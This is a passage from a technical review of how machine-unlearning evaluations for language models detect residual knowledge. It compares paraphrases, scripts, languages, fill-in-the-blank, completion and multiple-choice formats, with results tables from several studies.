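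Gradient ascent (GA) left the probability at 83% even on the usual wording, so the result on reworded questions is weak evidence that rewording caused a leak. All 13 methods scored lower on the reworded questions than on the ones used in training. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the learning rates so that every method kept similar utility, which seems to have left most of the knowledge in place. The pattern was the same for their questions about Harry Potter, where the ROUGE score after GA was 94% on the usual wording and 93% on the new one, compared with 44% and 41% for the reference model.

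Their clearest case of leakage through rewording is a single example. They used ULD, a method that subtracts the output of a helper model trained to remember the text to be forgotten. When asked which genre the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is most known for, the unlearned model wrongly answered travelogues. When asked for which genre of literature he is "best recognized", it correctly answered French literature.

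Another way to reword a question is to replace the subject's name with an alias. Wang and colleagues did this, turning a question about Prince Charles's son into one about the son of Charles Philip Arthur George. After unlearning with either GA or NPO, the model still assigned the right answer a probability of about 83%, compared with 17% for the reference model. These methods removed little knowledge elsewhere in the study, so weak unlearning may explain most of this gap too. An alias is still worth including in any test about a person, since the forget set may use only one version of the name.

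### Which rewordings leak most

Skow and colleagues tested whether some kinds of rewording leak more than others, using 25 paraphrase types from linguistics. They had GPT-5.4 reword TOFU's 4,000 questions using only the types that suited each question, which produced 52,916 rewordings. They then unlearned the facts with SimNPO and compared the types in pairs. For each question that two types shared, the type whose wording gave the right answer a higher probability won. A type that leaks about as much as the others therefore wins about 50% of the time.

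Nine types appeared on enough shared questions for a ranking, which averages over three model families:

| Type of rewording | What changes | Questions | Win rate before unlearning | Win rate after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | A different modal construction, with a verb such as "can" or "might" | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordination | Information moves into or out of a subordinate clause | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% |
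| Sentence mood | A question becomes a request or a statement | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Standard synonym | One word replaces another with the same usual meaning | 91 | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym in context | A phrase replaces one that means the same in this sentence | 92 | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Sentence structure | Information moves between clauses or sentences | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Word or phrase | Several words replace one, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3% | 43.4% |
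| Voice | Active becomes passive, or similar | 26 | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | The same parts come in another order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Modal-verb rewordings ranked first in all three model families after unlearning. They had already ranked first before unlearning, by a wider margin, so their position mostly reflects questions that are easy for any model to answer. There were also only 28 of these questions.

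The change between the last two columns is more informative. After unlearning, every type that rearranges the sentence (subordination, sentence mood, sentence structure, voice and word order) became more effective relative to the others, and every type that swaps words or modal verbs became less effective. A likely reason is that a question with one synonym swapped in still resembles the forget question closely enough to trigger the forgetting, while a rearranged question resembles it less. A tester who can try only a few rewordings should therefore turn the question into a request and move part of it into a subordinate clause before trying synonyms.

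Win rates show which wording comes out ahead but not by how much. Skow and colleagues give one example of the gap, for a question about an author born in Baku on a certain date. After unlearning, the right name had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name" and put the date before the city. Some of this gap may have existed before unlearning. The ranking covers only English questions and one unlearning method, and another method could rank the wordings differently.

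### Rewording the answer

Answers can also be reworded, especially when they are whole sentences, as in TOFU, rather than a year. GA and NPO lower the probability of only the wording in the forget set. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability unlearned models give to a reworded version of the right answer, using Llama-2-7B and TOFU's 1% forget set. When the question was also reworded, six existing methods left the reworded answer with an average probability between 10% (ULD) and 18% (DPO).

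They interpret this as a sign that the models can still recall the fact. The numbers are hard to interpret without a retain-only reference model. In their figures for the original answers, the reference model gave the right answer a probability of 15% on the same reworded questions. A TOFU answer repeats many words from its question, so a model that has never heard of the author can predict those words well. The 10% to 18% may therefore be no more than a model would give without knowing the fact. Rewording the question as well added only 0.4 to 1.2 points for the four methods with both figures.

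Wang and colleagues also looked for the fact inside the network. Researchers can convert the activations at each layer of a language model into a provisional ranking of next tokens. After GA, the first key token of the right answer rose quickly in this ranking in the middle layers and stayed near the top in the final ones. If the network still computes the answer partway through, a small change in the prompt may be enough to make the model output it. The ranking doesn't show which change will do this, so tests with reworded questions are still needed.

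### A change of script

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters. Romanised and native-script Hindi have the same words and meaning but almost no tokens in common, so switching between them is a severe form of rewording. Skow and colleagues ran unlearning on romanised Hindi questions with native-script answers, then asked about the same facts in both scripts.

In one example, the question was which genre an invented author mainly writes in. Unlearning cut the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in romanised Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in native script.

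The averages show the same pattern. Skow and colleagues ran SimNPO and RMU 16 times in all, half with romanised forget questions and half with native-script ones, and tested 318 facts. They measured forgetting as the increase in the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. When the test questions used the same script as the forget questions, this increase was 6.05 higher for SimNPO and 8.26 higher for RMU than when the scripts differed. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 6.05 corresponds to a factor of about 400 in probability.

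Forgetting depended on how the question was written, even though the answer kept the same tokens. The earlier example about Stephen King's birth year had suggested that forgetting should carry over fairly well under that condition. GA-style training lowers the probability of an answer after a particular kind of prompt, but may not lower it after a prompt that looks different enough.

### Other languages

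In the widest test of this kind, Skow and colleagues taught each of 81 models a set of facts in one of 27 languages. They then used three methods to unlearn the facts in that language, and asked about them in 173 other combinations of language and script. Every run followed their 95% stopping rule. The table shows how much of the gap between the original and the reference model had closed in the other languages. This equals 100% minus the residual access.

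| Method | Question translated, answer not | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Residual access in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

When only the question was translated, all three methods still removed more than 90% of the gap on average. Much more of the gap remained when the answer was translated too, especially with RMU. GradDiff's figure is above 100% because its residual access was negative.

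Translating the question had only a small effect, which seems to contradict the Hindi result. One possible reason is that these models unlearned the facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the Hindi example, the forget questions used the script in which the model knew the fact less well, and after unlearning the model could still answer the native-script question, which it had answered better from the start.

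Leakage differs widely between languages, which an average does not show. With RMU, models kept on average three quarters of their access in their worst language. That language was Russian for 27 of the 70 models in this comparison and English for 10. With SimNPO, the worst language varied a lot, and the most common one, Kannada, was worst for only 5 models. With GradDiff, 12 models had no language above the reference level. Testing in one or two extra languages would therefore miss many of the leaks, although Russian is a sensible choice for RMU.

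These percentages cover only languages in which the model could use the facts before unlearning, which were about 65% of the languages for the Aya and Qwen models but 30% for Llama. Larger multilingual models may leak in more languages than these small ones did, because users can question them in more languages. All the scores are probabilities, but written replies leak too. When Skow and colleagues taught models the facts in six languages and unlearned them only in English, 55% of the replies to questions about the unlearned facts gave those facts in full.

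Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each way of reaching the same information an access path, a term that covers paraphrases, translations, other scripts and disguised queries. They argue that passing a test on one path is weak evidence of privacy, and they demonstrate this with TOFU in five languages plus romanised Hindi and Chinese. Bilingual reviewers approved 93% to 99% of the translations in a sample of 400 per language.

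The pass mark is TOFU's own. For each forget question, TOFU computes the ratio between the probability of wrong answers and that of a reworded right answer. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution as those of the retain-only reference model. If the p-value is above 0.1, the test finds no significant difference between the two models and the unlearned model passes. The table gives the p-values for Llama 3 after unlearning with UNLEARN, the paper's own method, which finds the part of the weights tied to the facts and subtracts it.

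| Language of unlearning | English | Spanish | Italian | Romanised Hindi | Native-script Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Native-script Hindi | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.154 |

Unlearning in English carried over to Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi. Unlearning in native-script Hindi passed only in that script. After unlearning in English, Aya 23, another multilingual model, passed in romanised Hindi and Chinese but failed in the native scripts of both. The invented authors' names look much the same in English and romanised Hindi, which may be why the forgetting carried over more easily between them.

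A model can fail this test without leaking answers, because it may suppress them more than a model that never learned them would. The size of the failure also matters, since 0.040 is close to the pass mark, while the original model scored below 0.00000000001 in every language. Lizzo and Heck tested only one method across languages and used only invented facts, as they acknowledge. Their results still support their recommendation that anyone who claims to have removed a fact should list the access paths they tested.

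They also offer an explanation for the uneven results. The weights involved in a fact overlap heavily between languages, but each language also has a smaller set of its own. Removing the shared weights made the model forget in all the languages, while removing one language's own weights mainly affected that language. Unlearning in a single language probably removes some of both, so how much the forgetting carries over to another language would depend on how much the two languages share.

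## Testing with blanks, completions and other changes of format

The model still has to write out the answer when a question is reworded or translated. Other formats change the task, so that the model has to fill in a blank to finish a statement, choose a letter in a multiple-choice test, or spell the answer one character at a time. Unlearned models leak by very different amounts in these formats. They can usually still answer multiple-choice items, but researchers disagree about blanks, partly because they use the word for quite different tests.

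### The same people in four formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to compare formats. It tests models on RWKU's 200 famous people with direct questions, blanks, multiple-choice items and questions whose answers the model has to spell out. It has 12,294 test items for the forget set and 22,758 for the retain set. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each blank into a multiple-choice item and each direct question into a spelling item, so the items in each pair test the same fact. The direct questions and the blanks aren't paired this way, so a gap in scores between them may partly reflect different facts.

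The researchers unlearned the first 100 people one at a time on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. GA and NPO trained on running text about the person, while refusal training and DPO used question-answer pairs. All four methods made five passes through their training data. The score was the probability the model gave to the right answer.

The table gives the results for Llama 3. The first row is the probability before unlearning, and the other rows show the share of it that each method removed. The figures in brackets are the falls on the retain set, which should be close to zero.

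| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| GA | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Refusal training | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |

Even after the largest fall, 58%, the right answer had a probability of 19%. Like RWKU, ORT has no retain-only reference model, so some of that remaining probability may come from guessing.

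### Refusals that need a question, and suppression that needs the same tokens

As in the King example, refusal training had less effect on fill-in-the-blank prompts than on direct questions, and almost none on multiple-choice items. The effect of DPO, which also trains on questions, declined in the same order. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure, meaning that the model refuses less as prompts move further from the training format.

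The retain-set figures suggest that the model learned to refuse questions in general more than questions about one person. Its probability of answering questions about people it was supposed to remember fell by 48%, and the researchers found refusals on unrelated subjects when they read its replies. Refusal training and DPO also did considerable harm on TriviaQA, a test of general ability where the model writes its own answers, but hardly changed the scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice. Subtracting the retain-set fall from the forget-set fall leaves refusal training with only about 10 points on direct questions, 5 on blanks and less than 1 on multiple choice. This subtraction is rough, since the two sets start from different probabilities.

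GA and NPO failed in another way, which Ye and colleagues call unseen token generalization failure. They did about equally well on direct questions and blanks, and most of that forgetting was specific to the target. But both were much weaker on multiple-choice items and spelled answers, which require tokens that the training did not cover. For example, a model normally writes "author" as one token but spells it as separate letters, and lowering the probability of "author" has little effect on those letters.

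The spelled answers are the better evidence for this explanation because they test the same facts as the direct questions, and GA's effect dropped from 42% to 15%. Multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because they also reflect guessing, so a 20% fall may reflect more forgetting than it seems to. The paper also proposes a method, ROCR, which changes how the model represents the person and leaves the answer tokens alone.

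### Checking for general damage

The results for Mistral do not necessarily contradict the explanation about tokens. GA cut the probability of spelled answers by 55% and NPO by 80%, far more than on Llama 3, but the retain-set probabilities also fell, by 42% and 72%. After NPO, the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers. It gave the right spelled answer a probability of 5.6% for people it should have forgotten and 7.6% for people it should have remembered. This ability was weak from the start, as the original Mistral scored 27% on spelled answers and 64% on direct questions.

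Results for the other formats on Mistral also need to be compared with the retain set. Refusal training lowered the probability on blanks by 24% for the forget set and 35% for the retain set, so it did more harm to the knowledge it was meant to protect. On multiple-choice items, GA, NPO, refusal training and DPO lowered forget-set scores by at most 3 points more than retain-set scores. Testers should run the retain set in every format they use for the forget set, because testing it only with direct questions would have missed most of the damage to spelling.

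A reading test is another way to find general damage. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi, Saha and colleagues, November 2024) extended TOFU with five formats: multiple choice, blanks, analogies, odd-one-out questions and reading comprehension. In the reading comprehension format, the prompt includes a passage about the author that contains the answer, so a model that has forgotten the author should still do well. After 30 steps of GradDiff on Llama 2 7B, the word overlap between the model's replies and the right answers fell from 0.57 to 0.17 for forgotten authors and to 0.26 for retained ones. The model had scored 0.42 before any training on TOFU. When a model can no longer pick an answer out of a passage in its prompt, its failure on ordinary questions is poor evidence that it has forgotten the facts.

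### Finishing the answer

Joshi and colleagues made fill-in-the-blank prompts by cutting off the end of TOFU's full-sentence answers. Each prompt gives the question and the start of the true answer, such as "Hina Ameen was born in", and the model has to complete it. They used question-answer pairs to unlearn 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors and tested the model every six steps.

The table shows GA at a point where it had removed most of the knowledge measured by direct questions. The reference is the model before it saw any TOFU data, which differs slightly from a retain-only model because it hasn't learned TOFU's answer style. The last column gives residual access, calculated with the formula from the published scores.

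| Model and format | Reference | Before unlearning | After GA | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, direct question (word overlap) | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.549 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B, blank (probability) | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0164 | 0.89 |
| Phi-1.5, direct question (word overlap) | 0.433 | 0.930 | 0.596 | 0.33 |
| Phi-1.5, blank (probability) | 0.057 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.86 |

GA had closed about 70% of the gap on direct questions but less than 15% on blanks. Llama scored so low on blanks, even before unlearning, that the prompt probably suited it badly, but Phi-1.5 shows the same pattern with higher scores. More training did lower the scores on blanks. By step 30, Llama's was slightly below the reference, but its overlap on questions about retained authors had also fallen from 0.94 to 0.31, which is lower than before it had learned about them.

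A likely reason for the difference is that the model can lose a sentence without losing the fact inside it. The probability of a full answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{opening} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{fact} \mid \text{question, opening})$$

Suppose the opening of an answer has probability 0.9, and the fact that follows has probability 0.9 given that opening. Unlearning then cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The probability of the full answer drops by a factor of 900, and the model no longer gives it. With NPO at β = 1, the training weight on this answer has also fallen from 1 to about 0.002, so further training will hardly change the probability of the fact. If a fill-in-the-blank question supplies the opening, the model gives the fact with its old probability of 0.9.

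In an experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers asked an unlearned model for an author's name, first with the plain question and then with the opening of the answer sentence supplied. With the opening supplied, the model gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time, and at every stage of unlearning it did so more often than after the plain question. The researchers conclude that training had suppressed the sentence template much more than the name.

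Extraction strength turns this into a score. The tester gives the model the question and the first part of the true answer, and finds the shortest opening after which the model writes the rest correctly. A score near 1 means the model needs almost no help. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) report extraction strength in *Cascade* for TOFU's 10% forget set, alongside the word overlap of ordinary replies. Their method, also called Cascade, weakens the activations linked to the forget set and lowers the probability of the answers. They also tried ordinary refusal training on one model.

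| Model and method | Word overlap of replies | Extraction strength, original | Retain-only | After unlearning | Residual access (extraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusal training | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Cascade | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B, Cascade | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Cascade | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

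The written replies in all four rows share almost no words with the right answers, but three of the models could still complete much of the answer when given its opening. After refusal training, the true answer also kept a probability of 0.79, which is consistent with a method that changes how a reply begins without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact.

Some methods show the opposite pattern. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own output with the forget answers made less likely, left Gemma with a word overlap of 0.54 on direct questions but an extraction strength of only 0.05, below the retain-only model's. On Gemma, Cascade ranks far ahead of UNDIAL in a test that uses only questions, but behind it in one that uses only completions.

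A worst-case score needs both questions and completions, because each can reveal knowledge that the other misses. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the unlearned Llama 2 answered a question about an author's universities by repeating the word "love", but it correctly filled in the blank with the University of Cambridge. When asked where the same author was born, it correctly answered Karachi, but it filled in the blank incorrectly.

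### Formats that cannot register a leak

A format is useful for measuring leakage only if the original model does much better on it than a model that never learned the facts. Several published formats fail this check. In Joshi and colleagues' four-option test, Llama 2 got 59% right before training on any TOFU data and 65% after learning all of it, a difference of 12 questions out of 200. Phi-1.5 scored 68% before and 64.5% after. Most of the wrong options were evidently easy to rule out, so an unlearned model's score on such a test doesn't measure leakage.

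The odd-one-out format did no better. The model has to find the one statement that comes from a different set, for example a fact about a forgotten author among facts about retained ones. Joshi and colleagues expected scores to rise as unlearning progressed, but Llama 2 scored between 20% and 23% throughout, slightly below the 25% expected by chance with four options. This isn't surprising, since a model's training contains no information about which authors someone will later choose to delete.

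Yu and colleagues designed a wider test that has a similar weakness. They ask about each of the 400 facts in TOFU's 10% forget set in five ways:

- The original question.
- A paraphrase.
- Indirect requests, such as "Tell me about" followed by the author's name.
- Clues, which mostly ask the model to fill in a blank.
- Extraction prompts, which repeat the question and press the model to reproduce the exact answer or make its best guess.

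The last three types have three templates each, which makes 4,400 replies per model. The researchers count how often a reply contains the exact answer or a known alias, and how many of the answer's words it contains.

| Model | Exact answer, average of five types | Exact answer, extraction prompts | Word overlap, average of five types | Word overlap, extraction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.27% | 17.75% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
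| Retain-only reference | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 9.42% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| PDU | 0.35% | 1.00% | 0.230 | 0.301 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

SimNPO clearly leaked, with an average residual access of 0.78 by word overlap. The other methods scored close to or below the retain-only model, and Cascade scored far below it. Pressing for an answer nearly doubled the exact answers from both SimNPO and the original model, so it worked better in general rather than exploiting a weakness specific to unlearned models.

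These low scores are limited evidence that the facts were forgotten, because even the original model, which had learned every fact, gave the exact answer in only 9.27% of cases on average. A reply that gives the right fact in other words often doesn't count, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can miss partial leaks. An indirect request may also get a long reply that never mentions the fact.

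Two of the three clue-prompt templates are flawed because their blank replaces the last quarter of the question instead of the answer. In the published example, the prompt asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei on a certain date "who ___". The natural way to fill this blank is with the author's genre, which the original question stated, and that reveals nothing about the name. The third template repeats the whole question, so it is close to another direct question.

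### Forgetting on the trained questions only

The studies so far unlearn in one format and test in others, but Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, put several formats into the forget set. They took claims from scientific papers in the training data of OLMo, an open model, and wrote up to eight questions on each: two multiple-choice, two true/false, two fill-in-the-blank and two assertion-reason. In an assertion-reason question, the model must judge whether each of two statements is true and whether one explains the other. They split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims and used one for unlearning and the other for testing.

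The table gives the share of questions that OLMo 3 7B got wrong after GradDiff on the first set of questions about computer science papers. A high figure means forgetting in the first two columns and damage in the last two.

| Format | Questions used for unlearning | Held-out questions, same claims | Retain set, cited papers | Retain set, other details of the same papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
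| Blank | 38.6% | 17.3% | 8.7% | 81.8% (9 of 11) |
| Assertion-reason | 50.6% | 17.6% | 32.8% | 61.8% |
| True/false | 67.3% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

Unlearning barely raised the error rate on the held-out questions, from 10.8% to 11.8%, but raised it from 5.8% to 41.8% on the questions used for unlearning. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppressed answers to particular questions without removing the underlying claims from the model.

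They also infer from the table that true/false and assertion-reason items are easier to forget than multiple-choice items and blanks, which they think need deeper understanding. Multiple-choice items did have the fewest errors on the trained questions in all six of their runs. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because assertion-reason errors were as common on retained details of the same papers as on the forget set, which suggests general damage. They noticed that the model often judged both statements correctly but could no longer say whether one explained the other.

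The true/false result is also odd because a model that had forgotten the claims would guess and get about half the statements wrong, but this one got 67% wrong on the trained set and none wrong on the held-out set. In the sample questions that Paul and colleagues print, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If the split put most true statements in one set and most false ones in the other, GradDiff could have produced both figures by making the model lean towards "False". A tester can avoid this by giving each set an equal mix of true and false statements.

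In a smaller check, Paul and colleagues wrote 50 open-ended questions about the computer science claims. After GradDiff, the average negative log probability of the right answer rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so some forgetting carried over to a format that training hadn't used. They ran this test on only one model and one method, and they give no retain-set figure to show how much of the rise was general damage.

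Forgetting did spread to the held-out questions in a few runs with Llama 3 8B. On medical papers, NPO with a retain term cut accuracy on the trained questions from 72% to 27% and on the held-out ones from 56% to 15%. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%. Its scores on the study's own retain sets went up, so a tester who looked only at those would have missed the drop.

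### Why the rankings disagree

In the studies by Ye and colleagues and Paul and colleagues, models kept the most knowledge, or close to it, on multiple-choice questions. The results for blanks vary much more. On Llama 3, Ye and colleagues found that GA removed slightly more knowledge when they tested with blanks than with direct questions, while Joshi and colleagues found that models kept nearly all of it on blanks after losing most of it on direct questions. The studies' designs differ enough to explain this. The table shows how each study would turn the fact about Stephen King's birth into a blank.

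| Study | What the blank would look like | What the forget set contained |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Stephen King was born in ___. | Running text for GA and NPO, questions for refusal training and DPO |
| Joshi and colleagues | When was Stephen King born? Stephen King was born in ___. | Questions with full-sentence answers |
| Paul and colleagues | Stephen King was born in ___ (1947/1951). | All four formats, including blanks |
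| Yu and colleagues | Complete the following fact: When was Stephen King ___. | Questions with full-sentence answers |

Running text contains many statements that look like Ye and colleagues' blanks, so GA and NPO had trained on text close to the test format. Joshi and colleagues trained on questions, then in testing supplied the sentence opening, the part that training had probably suppressed most. Paul and colleagues' blanks are two-option questions, so a random guess is right half the time. Their error rates for blanks cannot be compared with those for four-option questions without correcting for guessing.

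The measures differ too. Ye and colleagues use the same kind of score in all four formats, while Joshi and colleagues use word overlap for direct questions, the percentage of correct choices for multiple-choice items, and a probability for blanks. So a 40% fall in one measure isn't equivalent to a 40% fall in another. Residual access puts the formats on a common scale, but a word-overlap score still doesn't respond to small changes the way a probability does.

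Models also do worse in some formats than others before any unlearning. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) turns multiple-choice items into matching true/false, blank and open-ended versions, and reports that ordinary models often get an item right in one format and wrong in another. It separately scores how many items a model can solve at all and how consistently it solves them across formats. Someone testing for leakage could calculate both scores for the original model first, to see whether some of the unevenness after unlearning was already there.

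*PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, sets useful rules for writing blanks. The blank must replace the answer in a statement, not a question, and only one short word or phrase should fit. Yes-or-no answers and lists are not allowed. These rules would exclude the blanks that Yu and colleagues cut from the ends of questions, as well as one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, which names three of an author's books and asks for the fourth.

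## Testing with multiple-choice questions

Unlearned models often keep more of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on any other kind, but multiple-choice scores are the easiest to misread. A model can pick the right answer by luck or because the other options are implausible, and it can miss a question about a fact it could still write out.

### Recognising an answer

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so a model can pick that answer even after unlearning has made it very unlikely. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of "1947" as Stephen King's birth year from 0.9 to 0.001. If someone asks for the year, the model will write something else. But if the other options are 1939, 1951 and 1958, each with a probability of 0.0001, then 1947 is still ten times as likely as any of them, and a model choosing among the four will pick it. A multiple-choice score falls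 only when unlearning makes a wrong option more likely than the right one.

The model also answers with a letter, and training on the forget text usually doesn't change how it chooses one. Refusal training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a version of refusal training that also rewards normal answers on the retain set. On WMDP's biology questions, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on open-ended questions from 6% to 15%, but lowered its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

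### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses at random among $n$ options on the rest. Its score is $s = k + (1-k)/n$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

With four options, a score of 25% means that the model knows nothing, and 62.5% means that it knows half the facts.

Correcting for guessing makes GA's effect in the ORT results look larger. On Llama 3, GA cut the probability of the right option from 71.5% to 57.2%, a fall of 20%. If the items have four options, a model that knew nothing would give the right one a probability of 25%, so only 46.5 points of the original score came from knowledge. GA removed 14.3 of those points, or 31%. It removed 49% on blanks, so guessing explains only part of the difference between the two formats.

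However, chance is often the wrong baseline. Llama 2 scored 59% on the four-option test by Joshi and colleagues before it was trained on any of TOFU's fictitious authors, apparently because the wrong options were easy to rule out. From that score, the formula would estimate that it knew 45% of the facts.

Options can also give the answer away in less obvious ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose considerably, although they expected nothing to carry over between invented people. They conclude that the questions share patterns a model can learn. With ten questions per author, some of the gain could also come from authors who appeared in both the training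 and held-out questions. Either way, a retain-only reference model picks up the same patterns, so its score is a better baseline than 25%. Using that score in the residual-access formula corrects for both guessing and weak options.

Small tests are also noisy. A model that guesses at random on 100 four-option items will score between about 17% and 33% about 95% of the time. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to about 22% to 28%.

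### Shuffling the options

The worst-case rule, which counts a fact as leaked if the model answers any form of the question correctly, can overstate leakage on multiple-choice items. A model that guesses independently on 15 versions of a four-option question has a $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 99%, chance of getting at least one right. Even four versions can be enough to make every fact count as leaked. If the tester puts the right answer in each of the four positions and the model always answers "A", it gets exactly one version of every item right.

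It is safer to count a leak only if the model picks the correct answer in all four positions. A random guesser does this on average once in 256 items, and a model that always picks "A" never does. This rule will miss facts the model knows if it strongly prefers one letter, so the average accuracy over the four positions is also worth reporting.

Shuffling also shows how much of the original score came from memory of particular questions. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares models trained on benchmark questions about images with models retrained without the forget questions. On the original questions, LLaVA scored 18 percentage points above its retrained version. Rotating the options cut this gap to 5 points. For Qwen, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. Without this check, a tester could conclude that a model had lost a fact when it had only lost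 a memorised option order.

An answer that changes after shuffling doesn't prove hidden knowledge either. In the same study, LLaVA's unlearned versions got 13% of the forget questions wrong in the original order but right in every variant. The retrained version, which had never trained on those questions, did the same on 26%.

### Scoring the letter or the answer text

Feng and colleagues define two ways to get a model's choice without asking it to write a reply. The usual one compares the probabilities of the letters after a prompt that contains the question $q$ and the lettered options $o$:

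$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi_\theta(\ell \mid q, o)$$

The other gives the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the four answer texts:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

Dividing by the length $|a|$ in tokens keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they are longer. This score is meaningless for an option such as "all of the above", because the model's input doesn't include the other options.

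These scores can give different results for the same model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two unlearned models on retain-set material to see whether the knowledge would come back. One had been unlearned with NPO on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, the other with RMU on running text. The models tended to recover the original model's accuracy when scored by letter, but they did not when scored by answer text, where the NPO model recovered least. The fine-tuning may have restored the ability to choose letters more than the ability to produce the answers.

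They found a similar gap with an attack that searches for a string of about 100 tokens to put before each question. With the string in place, the unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when scored by answer letter, but only 26.3% when scored on its written answers. Both scores were measured under attack, so they shouldn't be read as ordinary leakage figures. Guessing also inflates the gap, because the questions had four options and 53.9% falls to about 39% after correcting for guessing, while written answers are much harder to guess.

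Feng and colleagues add that the string itself might supply answers. Each choice among four letters takes two bits to store, so 55% of the answers to this test would fit into about 1,430 bits, and a 100-token string can hold about 1,500. But the attackers tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, so it can't have stored most of the answers that way. It could still have helped the model choose letters in general.

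A tester can score a letter answer by checking which of the four letters is most likely, or whether the right letter is more likely than every other token in the vocabulary. Feng and colleagues tried both methods and a test of written answers on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough.

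| What the model had to do | Effect of RMU on successes | Effect of NPO on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the right letter above the other three | Slight fall | Slight fall |
| Rank the right letter above every other token | Large fall | Large fall |
| Write the answer | Fall | Rise |

The first two rows suggest that the models could still identify the right letter after all the letters had become unlikely outputs. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in Llama 3. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, well below those of the tokens in the malformed text that the model produced. A forced choice among four letters hides this damage because it always returns an answer.

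Alternatively, the model can reply freely, and a judge model can assess the reply by reading it with the question and options. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) uses such a judge and reports that it removes the instability that reordering the options causes in token-probability scores. The tested model may still change its answer when the options are reordered, so shuffling is still necessary.

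### Prompt layout and an "I don't know" option

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option might reduce guessing. Gu and colleagues tried this on the biology questions and counted how often each model chose that option. As a control, they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chooses "I don't know" because of its meaning should not choose the irrelevant sentence.

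They also tested seven prompt layouts. Four labelled the options A to E but changed the line breaks or the wording of the instruction. The other three used lowercase letters or the names of Greek letters. The table gives the results for the model with 8 billion parameters, with the fifth option always last. The spread is the standard deviation across layouts of how often the model chose the fifth option.

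| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence | Spread across layouts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 2.4% | 23.7 |
| Refusal training | 9.8% | 1.9% | 11.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
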